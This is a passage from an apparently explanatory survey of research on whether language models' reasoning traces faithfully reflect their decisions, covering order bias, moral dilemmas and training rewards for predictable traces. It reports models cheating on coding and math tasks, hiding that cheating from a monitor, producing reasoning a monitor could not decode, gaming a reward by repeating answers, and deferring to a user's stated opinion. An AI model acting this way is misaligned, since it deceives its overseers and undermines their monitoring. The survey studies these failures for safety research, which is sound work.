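In the main editing experiment, the researchers added one of three sentences of equal length to the unaltered opening of a trace that a model had written. The neutral sentence said only that the model should consider the details carefully. The priority sentence said that "protecting a living animal here should take priority over protecting property". The factual reminder said that "the subject faces little risk while the object faces immediate damage". The model then continued reasoning and made its choice. The table gives the share of runs in which it chose the person or animal.

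| Model | Neutral sentence | Priority sentence | Factual reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32% | 60% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57% | 86% | 52% |
| dots3-note-prev | 18% | 56% | 14% |

The priority sentence raised the share by 19 to 38 percentage points. The factual reminder made models choose the object more often, but only by 0.7 to 5.2 points.

This doesn't mean that facts count for little, because in the published example the reminder only repeated what the model had just written, that the object's risk was high and the animal's was low. The priority sentence was new, and it nearly amounts to a verdict, since anyone who accepts it will choose the dog. The experiment still shows that stating a weight in the trace can change the outcome, which is part of what deliberation requires.

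The researchers also did the reverse, replacing priority claims that the models had written themselves with neutral sentences, which gives better evidence about ordinary traces. The three Qwen models then chose the person or animal 10 to 15 percentage points less often, and rewording the claims without changing their meaning didn't have the same effect. The fourth model's choices shifted in the same direction, but that could have been due to chance. Even without the claim, the Qwen models chose the person or animal more than half the time. Other sentences in the trace, or something outside the text, may have supported the same choice.

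One stated consideration can affect a choice while another has no detectable effect. In another experiment, models first answered separate questions about how much risk each side faced, and the researchers then removed the direction of that judgment from the conversation. The share of runs in which dots3-note-prev chose the object fell from 97% to 82%. For Qwen3.5-27B, it went from 40% to 46%, well within the margin of error. Qwen could have compared the risks again from the facts in the question. Still, a Qwen trace would be suspect if it presented the earlier risk judgment as decisive, and more believable if it cited the priority rule.

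Finally, the researchers cut traces short on eight scenes in which models had been especially likely to choose the person or animal. Qwen3.5-27B made that choice in 66% of its complete traces, but in only 28% to 38% when it had to answer after the first 64, 128 or 256 tokens. Its later reasoning therefore changed many of its decisions. The effect was smaller or less consistent in the other three models, and the test used only 32 traces per model.

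### Similar reasons for different dilemmas

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about moral reasoning in language models. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about stolen food. A judge model assigned each response to one of the six stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The judge put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, where the researchers place only about 20% of people.

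The average stage also varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when ratings match perfectly, was above 0.90. Kasat and colleagues conclude that models have learned to sound morally mature and apply the same rhetoric to every problem.

This correlation is weak evidence that the stated considerations have no effect. It compares stage scores, not texts or verdicts. A trace about a duty to keep promises and a trace about a right to life can both belong to the top stages while giving entirely different reasons. The calculation also treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, so a high value means mainly that the models kept their relative positions across dilemmas.

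The same study compared the Kohlberg stage of each model's reasons with the stage of its chosen action. The association was fairly strong overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for lower-stage actions. Kasat and colleagues call this an inconsistency, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same action with reasons from any stage.

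A comparison by Li and colleagues gives a stronger reason for doubt. They tested Qwen3.5-4B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The two versions chose the person or animal at similar rates, 28% and 32%. Among matched cases in which both did so, the share of explanations based mainly on a general protection rule rose from 33% to 79%. The version before post-training more often cited dangers that weren't in the scene. If the same choice can come with such different reasons, some of those reasons may have been made up to fit it. But post-training could also have changed why the model makes the choice, and these were short explanations written without a reasoning trace.

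### The tie-breaker problem

When the reasons are nearly even, a very small influence can settle the choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured one such influence, the order of the options. Seven models chose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and level of risk. Each model saw every pair in both orders, so a model that picked the same position both times was choosing by position rather than content.

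| Type of choice | Same position picked both times |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| The two are about equally attractive | 42% |

An option's position determined none of the models' choices when one option was clearly better, but it determined a large share of the close ones. The models answered without reasoning, so this test doesn't show whether reasoning would have reduced this effect.

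Buchanan and Foster then asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The figures below convert the paper's estimates of the bias into the chance that a model picks the first of two equally good portfolios. An unbiased model would pick the first one 50% of the time.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
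| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% |

With reasoning, the bias grew in three models, while in the fourth, Qwen, it reversed and became larger. Reasoning also generally made the models respond more strongly to return and risk, but the bias grew by more. Without reasoning, being listed first influenced Llama's choice about as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return, and with reasoning this rose to about 14 points. Qwen's reversal is less convincing, because its bias also changed sign without reasoning when the researchers used a different sample of portfolio pairs.

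The same thing could happen with Sarah. Suppose the model writes a balanced trace, then answers "go" in 95% of reruns when the user lists that option first and "rest" in 95% when the user lists that one first. The trace may correctly report that both reasons counted and were nearly even, but the order of the options decided the answer, and the trace doesn't mention it. A reader can't predict the answer because of that omission, so the low score is fair. In the earlier breakdown of a reader's loss, this is information in the prompt that never reached the trace.

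As before, the tester can distinguish this case from a genuinely close decision by generating the answer several times from the finished trace. If nearly all the answers agree, the tester can keep the trace, swap the order of the options in the question and ask again. If the answer changes, the order of the options is the cause.

A model could make such a trace faithful by adding the sentence "The reasons are about even, so I'll take the first option." The reader could then predict the answer from its true cause.

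Order may also affect what the model writes. A model that favors whichever option comes first may argue more strongly for it in the trace. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the traces may rationalize the bias in this way, although they report only the size of the bias, not the content of the traces. A reader would easily predict the answer from such a trace, so the test would not detect that the trace omits the influence of order. Answer-predictability tests can therefore detect a hidden tie-breaker only when it leaves the text balanced. To find the others, the tester must have the model write new traces with the options in each order and compare the verdicts.

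### Letting the model say it is undecided

Part of the penalty for balance comes from forcing the model to choose. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) allows a third answer. It contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and politics, along with descriptions of characters who hold different values. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" when asked whether a character would find a particular action acceptable. The right answer is "ambiguous" if the character holds two conflicting values equally.

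The 14 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did poorly on these ties. GPT-5 recognized 24% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet 51%, and the best model, Mistral-123B, 63%. Guessing would have given 33%. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when the character felt the force of both values but put one first, but it usually chose one value even when the character put neither first.

In one case, a character had to choose between taking money from a customer's account without consent and letting a colleague lose her job. Qwen3-32B wrote that the answer might be no, then added that "maybe they see it as a necessary evil", and then answered with a flat "No". A reader would struggle to predict that answer, and nothing in the trace explains why it was so firm. But the firmness may be misleading, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable output, and "No" could have been only slightly more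 probable than "ambiguous". Claude 4 Sonnet tended to answer "ambiguous" when the wording in its trace was uncertain and to give a clear answer when the wording was decisive.

With the third option available, a reader who finds the reasons in a trace like Claude's evenly matched can predict "ambiguous" and be right. Testers could therefore treat balanced traces less unfairly by letting the model report a tie. This won't work when the model has to act, since Sarah must either go or stay at home.

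Lee and colleagues also found that traces leading to wrong answers favored one side early and then stuck to it more often than traces leading to right answers did. They call these patterns early commitment and overcommitment. For ties, this is partly true by definition, because a trace that wrongly ends in "yes" or "no" must have favored a side at some point. Still, the failed traces would do well on an answer-predictability test, particularly one that shows the reader only the opening of the trace.

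### Scoring the weighing itself

Another approach is to grade how well a trace weighs the considerations, whichever side it ends on. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The criteria cover whether a trace identifies the relevant considerations, explains how they interact, reasons clearly, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a trace shouldn't do. A judge model checks which criteria the trace meets.

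To check whether the scores depended on the verdict, the researchers had experts write strong traces for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of traces averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Here is an invented rubric in the same style for Sarah's question.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizes the promise as a reason to go | +3 |
| Recognizes the tiredness as a reason to rest | +2 |
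| Explains how the degree of tiredness affects the comparison | +3 |
| Recommends what to do | +2 |
| Treats one consideration as the only one that matters | −2 |

A trace's score is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria it meets and the negative criteria it avoids, out of 12. Four traces would compare as follows if the model answered "go" after each.

| Trace | Rubric score | Reader's probability for "go" |
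|---|---|---|
| Explains why the reasons are nearly even, with no verdict | 83% | 50% |
| Lists both reasons without comparing them | 58% | 50% |
| Weighs both reasons, then decides | 100% | 95% |
| Argues only for going | 42% | 95% |

The rubric gives the nearly even trace twice the score of the one-sided trace, while the answer-predictability test ranks the one-sided trace higher. The rubric also distinguishes an explained tie from a bare list, which the reader's prediction can't do. Both methods favor the trace that weighs the reasons and then decides.

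A trace that reaches no decision still loses points for not recommending anything. About 16% of the criteria in *MoReBench* concern useful guidance, and Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32% of these. The paper reports that the model's traces often analyzed the considerations in a detached way and proposed a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps.

A low score may also reflect the rubric. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own rubrics, as the human experts had. Rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what was in the human ones, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule about how general the criteria should be. Rewriting the rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

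Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models have far more knowledge of moral considerations than their answers suggest. Their comparison may be too lenient, since a long list of general points will match many of the human criteria, and a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of them. But if they are right, models often leave out considerations they could have listed. A reasoning trace with such omissions is less thorough by the experts' standard, but it may faithfully describe a decision in which the model never used those considerations.

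The opposite error is possible too. A model could invent a careful comparison after settling on its answer and still get full marks.

### Predicting a probability

Readers can predict the probability of an answer instead of the answer itself. In *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for comparing explanation methods, the reader was a second language model. It saw examples of the behavior of the model being explained, with explanations, and estimated that model's probability of answering "yes" to new questions. The questions covered subjects such as ethical reasoning and the behavior of advanced AI, and many had no right answer. They had unusual premises so that the reader couldn't rely on general knowledge. The main score measured how far the estimate was from the true probability.

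Scoring probabilities suits close calls because it corrects for the model's indecision. If the model answers "go" 60% of the time and the reader predicts 60%, the reader gets a perfect score, even though nobody could reliably predict any single answer. A reader who predicts 50% scores slightly worse, but the same prediction would score much worse if the model answered "go" 99% of the time.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation, including the model's own written rationalizations. Averaged over all the topics, none helped the reader more than having no explanation. Their test used new questions, so it measured whether explanations generalize, not whether a trace accounts for the answer that follows it.

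To apply the idea to a reasoning trace, a tester would have to decide whether the reader should predict how often the model answers "go" when given the finished trace or how often it does when it writes a new trace each time. The two rates can differ widely, so a reader who is right about one could be badly wrong about the other.

Asking readers to predict probabilities would also make it harder to exploit an allowance for ties. Emmons and colleagues worried that a model could reason badly and then claim to have guessed. If the model claims in its trace that the choice was close, a reader who believes it will predict a probability near 50%. If the model then gives the same answer in 99% of reruns, the reader's prediction will score poorly, showing that the claim was false.

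## Training models to be predictable from their reasoning

Marking down a balanced trace in a test produces one misleading score, but training on that score changes how the model writes from then on. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more common. If predictable traces score slightly better, the model will gradually write more of them.

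Even a slight advantage can matter because most of the methods below build on GRPO, a training algorithm that compares each response with others to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the spread. If two responses are equally correct and differ only in how predictable the answer is from the trace, scoring 0.95 and 0.97, the division makes that gap count as much as one between 0.50 and 0.97. On Sarah's question, which has no correct answer, predictability could supply the entire training signal.

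A model can make its answers easier to predict from its reasoning traces by stating the answer early, omitting the arguments against it, or stating which consideration prevailed. Only the last method preserves the deliberation in the trace.

### Rewarding agreement between trace and answer

Training that rewards only correct answers can produce reasoning traces that disagree with the model's answers. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found this in a multimodal model that was given first-person videos and chose the person's next action. In one case, the trace suggested moving a ball to the golf tee, but the model's answer was to hit it. After ordinary GRPO training, a judge model found that the trace supported the answer only 57.9% of the time.

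Their remedy uses an answer-predictability test as a reward. A slowly updated copy of the model takes the question and the trace as input and assigns a probability to the original answer. A correct response gets a bonus if this probability is near or above the average for correct responses in its group. Probabilities above 0.95 count as 0.95, so raising the probability beyond that point doesn't increase the reward.

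Consistency rose to 82.4%, but the bonus accounts for only about half of the increase. Chen and colleagues also removed a standard penalty for drifting away from the original model, and removing that penalty alone raised consistency to 70.0%.

For close decisions, this bonus rewards the wrong traces. If the model's choice about Sarah is a real toss-up, the copy can't predict it from an honest trace, and that trace misses the bonus whenever the other traces in its group state a verdict. The copy also probably shares any priority the model leaves unstated, so a trace can earn the bonus without stating that priority. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to state the verdict. Explaining why the model favored the promise adds little, because the copy can predict the choice without the explanation.

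*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different check. After the model answers, the program shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again with its original trace provided. The model gets the highest reward only if both answers agree and are correct.

| Measure on MMVU, a video benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO | With the shuffling reward |
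|---|---|---|---|
| Judge finds trace and answer consistent | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |

The reward greatly improved the behavior it targeted, but it did little more than restore the consistency that GRPO had removed. Huang and colleagues attribute the low shuffling scores to traces that end with a letter, such as "thus the answer is (C)", because the letter points to the wrong option once the options are shuffled. The simplest fix is to have traces end with the answer in words.

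One advantage of shuffling for deliberation is that a model that uses option order as a hidden tie-breaker will contradict itself and lose reward. But a model that honestly reports a close call will also lose reward. If "go" is the answer marked correct and the model gives it 60% of the time from the finished trace, both answers will be right only 36% of the time. Adding a verdict that raises the 60% to 97% would make both answers right 94% of the time.

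*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier to estimate whether a trace supports its answer, and used the estimate as a reward. It defines a trace as inconsistent if it points to a different answer or gives no substantive evidence for the one chosen. However, GPT-5 labeled the classifier's training examples by extracting a conclusion from each trace and comparing it with the answer, and it counted a trace with no extractable conclusion as inconsistent. Under those instructions, a careful account of a near tie fails, and a trace that says only "she should go" passes despite giving no evidence.

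Inconsistency fell on all five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the largest and newest of the four trained models, with the sharpest drop, from 16.3% to 3.4%, on a set of visual puzzles. The smallest model's inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8% on one mathematics benchmark.

Agreement between trace and answer didn't become a better sign of correctness. On the same mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's consistent and correct responses rose from 9.1% to 15.5% of the total, while its consistent but wrong responses rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. About 23% of the consistent responses were correct before the change and about 22% after.

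Cao and colleagues also tried adding the consistency score directly to the other rewards, instead of normalizing it separately. Inconsistency fell to about 0.5% on two benchmarks, but accuracy was lower than with their full method on all five. They attribute this to the consistency score dominating late in training, when the responses to a question differ little in correctness. The same amplification would affect Sarah's question from the start of training.

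### Rewarding traces that set answers apart

Anwar and colleagues proposed a reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The model writes 16 responses to a question. For each answer, the program compares how probable the model finds it after its own trace with how probable it finds it, on average, after all 16 traces:

reward = log p(answer | question, own trace) − log (average of p(answer | question, trace) over all 16 traces)

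The reward is high when a trace makes its own answer more likely than the other traces do. Suppose the model writes 16 traces about Sarah. The table gives the average reward in bits, before the scaling and cap that Anwar and colleagues apply.

| The 16 traces | Model's answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All balanced, with no verdict | "Go" 60% of the time after each | 0 |
| All conclude "go" | "Go" 97% of the time after each | 0 |
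| All weigh both sides; ten conclude "go" and six "rest" | Match the verdict 97% of the time | 0.77 |
| Ten argue only for going, six only for resting | Match the argument 97% of the time | 0.77 |

Stating a verdict in the trace adds no reward if every trace reaches the same verdict. In a close call, the model gets more reward if the random choice of verdict happens in the trace rather than after it. The trace can then include the arguments for both sides or for only one, because the reward is the same.

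Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks that allow cheating. In a coding task, the model could pass two visible tests without solving the general problem. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but an empty statement passed if it compiled. A monitor read each trace, and the model earned extra reward when the monitor classified the trace as not cheating.

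| Task | Monitor accuracy without the new reward | With it | Cheating without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 28.5% | 88.9% | 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Mathematics | 6.4% | 94.3% | 96.9% | 1.3% |
| Lean | 0.8% | 51.2% | 98.4% | 25.8% |

The large fall in cheating makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Because the newly trained models seldom cheated, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 88% of the time on coding, 99% on mathematics and 74% on Lean. Coverage, Emmons and colleagues' measure of how complete a trace is, provides better evidence that the traces improved. On a scale from 0 to 4, it rose from 1.67 to 2.60 for coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 for Lean, but barely changed for mathematics.

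The obvious shortcut is to copy the answer into the trace, which is leakage. To check for this, Anwar and colleagues compared these models with models trained on a reward they couldn't get by cheating. Copying was no more common on coding or mathematics, but on Lean the complete output appeared in 53% of traces, up from none. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task, so copying doesn't explain the monitor's success at detecting cheating. The deletion check doesn't show how well a reader could predict the answer without the copied text, or how much reward the models got from copying.

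A second experiment is more relevant to the worry about deliberation. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with the same reward on graduate-level science questions, and in one version told it that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. A judge found deliberate gaming in only 0.9% of responses. The mutual-information estimate was 26% higher, but the researchers didn't consider the difference meaningful. A capable model will therefore repeat the answer when it knows what is rewarded, but the researchers didn't record whether the model also considered fewer alternatives.

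Another limitation is that the mutual-information reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning can score well even if another model can't decode it. In an experiment that rewarded a small model for misleading a monitor, one of five runs with the mutual-information reward produced reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode. That run had by far the highest mutual information and failed at its task. The reward also doesn't encourage the model to disclose an unstated priority. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities, though they expect that to make training harder.

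### Rewarding predictions about changed questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace when it helps a reader predict the model's answer to a different question. In their main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a user's opinion, and the second question omits it. The reader sees the original question, trace and answer, then predicts how the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to acknowledge the cue, and the rewrite is kept if it leads the reader to the correct prediction. Training then makes traces that led to correct predictions more likely and traces that led to wrong ones less likely.

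Suppose a user's remark has led the model to tell Sarah to rest, when it would otherwise have said "go". Stating "rest" early doesn't help the reader predict the answer without the remark, and arguing only for resting misleads the reader. The reader predicts correctly if the model writes in its trace that it would have put the promise first but is deferring to the user. Inventing such an influence would also mislead the reader, who would expect the answer to change without the remark when it doesn't.

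The published example closely resembles this. A woman ate a donut her husband had said he was saving. She asked whether that was morally unacceptable and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act possibly rude but minor and agreed with her. After training, its reasoning included both the case against her view and its reason for agreeing with her anyway. It wrote that eating the donut disregarded her husband's expectations and that it would normally answer "yes", but that it would adjust its response to match her opinion.

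Hase and Potts scored readers on catching influential cues without raising false alarms. Training the models raised this score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On sentence-pair questions, readers caught 87% of influential cues after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

The method helps keep a consideration in the trace only if the changed questions test it. If testers remove only the user's remark, the model can write "I'd say go, but you want her to rest" and leave out both the promise and the tiredness. To keep those in the trace, the training would need to vary them too. When Hase and Potts used a broader mix of related questions, readers' accuracy improved by only about two points.

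Training also helped less with cues that argued against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The readers' score rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that recommended an answer. Hase and Potts suspect a general weakness with negation. Whatever the cause, this matters for deliberation, because deliberating often means asking what counts against the leading option.

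Close calls also remain a problem. The researchers mostly had the model give its most probable output, so a remark that raises the probability of "rest" from 49% to 51% looks as decisive as one that raises it from 5% to 95%. The training could teach the model to name the remark in both cases without teaching it to indicate when the choice was close.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

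Jia and colleagues keep the same reward but change how the model learns from it. Ordinary training can strengthen a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the trace. They tried four ways of weakening that route.

- The update mask prevents the answer from drawing directly on the question while the program calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation intact but blocks the learning signal along the direct route.
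- CoT Gradient lets only the text of the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the question, so that relying on it directly becomes less useful.

In one experiment, a model learned arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, it learned to follow wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention hints more often. In another experiment, models repaired code but could pass the visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs. They still cheated under every method, but every method except the gradient mask made them write the cheat into the trace more often.

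CoT Gradient also generalized to a situation not seen in training. Jia and colleagues used it to train a model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested the model with wrong hints. The model followed the hints about as often as a normally trained model did, but its traces reflected them far more reliably. Its accuracy without hints was no lower.

These methods don't reward predictability, so they don't directly reward a model for hiding the losing side. They may still encourage it to state a verdict. Under the update mask, for example, the answer has to come from the trace, and the simplest trace is one that already contains the answer. That could be an explanation of why the promise prevailed or just the word "go".

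Choosing between methods could also reintroduce the bias. Jia and colleagues count lower uncertainty about the answer, given the trace, as an improvement. A developer who tried all four methods and kept the one with the lowest uncertainty would be selecting for predictability, even if training didn't reward it.

### Measured changes in the traces

None of these studies appears to have counted the alternatives or considerations in traces before and after training, so the loss of deliberation is only a prediction. The few relevant measurements are of length and backtracking.

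| Training | Compared with | Trace length | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, coding | Training that doesn't reward cheating | 1.46 times as long | Not reported |
| Mutual information, mathematics | Same | 1.91 times as long | Not reported |
| Mutual information, Lean | Same | 5.1 times as long | In 4.76% of traces, against 0.52% |
| Counterfactual simulation, reinforcement learning only | Before training | 187 words, up from 137 | Not reported |
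| Counterfactual simulation, with rewriting | Before training | 133 words, down from 137 | Not reported |

The backtracking figure is some evidence against the prediction. On Lean, the model often drafted a formal statement in its trace and sometimes corrected it before answering. These corrections were about nine times as common in traces about five times as long, so length alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But correcting a faulty draft is different from weighing two good reasons, and more than 95% of the traces contained no correction.

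The length of a reasoning trace is a poor measure of how many considerations it contains. In the coding task, Anwar and colleagues found the longest traces in models that had learned to hide their cheating from the monitor. Raising the cap on the mutual-information reward generally shortened the traces, which the researchers think strips them down to their most informative parts. With a small model and too high a cap, the traces became very simple and many of the outputs were degenerate. Of these results, this is the closest to the predicted loss, but the model had also stopped doing its task.

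Other parts of the training could also make the text longer or shorter. Huang and colleagues, for instance, gave a separate bonus to correct responses within a set length range, so a change in length under their method wouldn't show the effect of the consistency reward.

Training might also lead a model to decide without deliberating. With the broader mix of related questions, Hase and Potts found that on one ethics dataset and on legal questions, readers improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without its traces, not because the traces helped more. *Position*, which argues for training models to be consistent, warns that they may settle into overly conservative behavior that trivially avoids contradiction, and leaves open when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. A model that learned always to put promises first would be easy to predict, and its traces could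 report that rule faithfully, but it would tell Sarah to visit her mother however ill she was.
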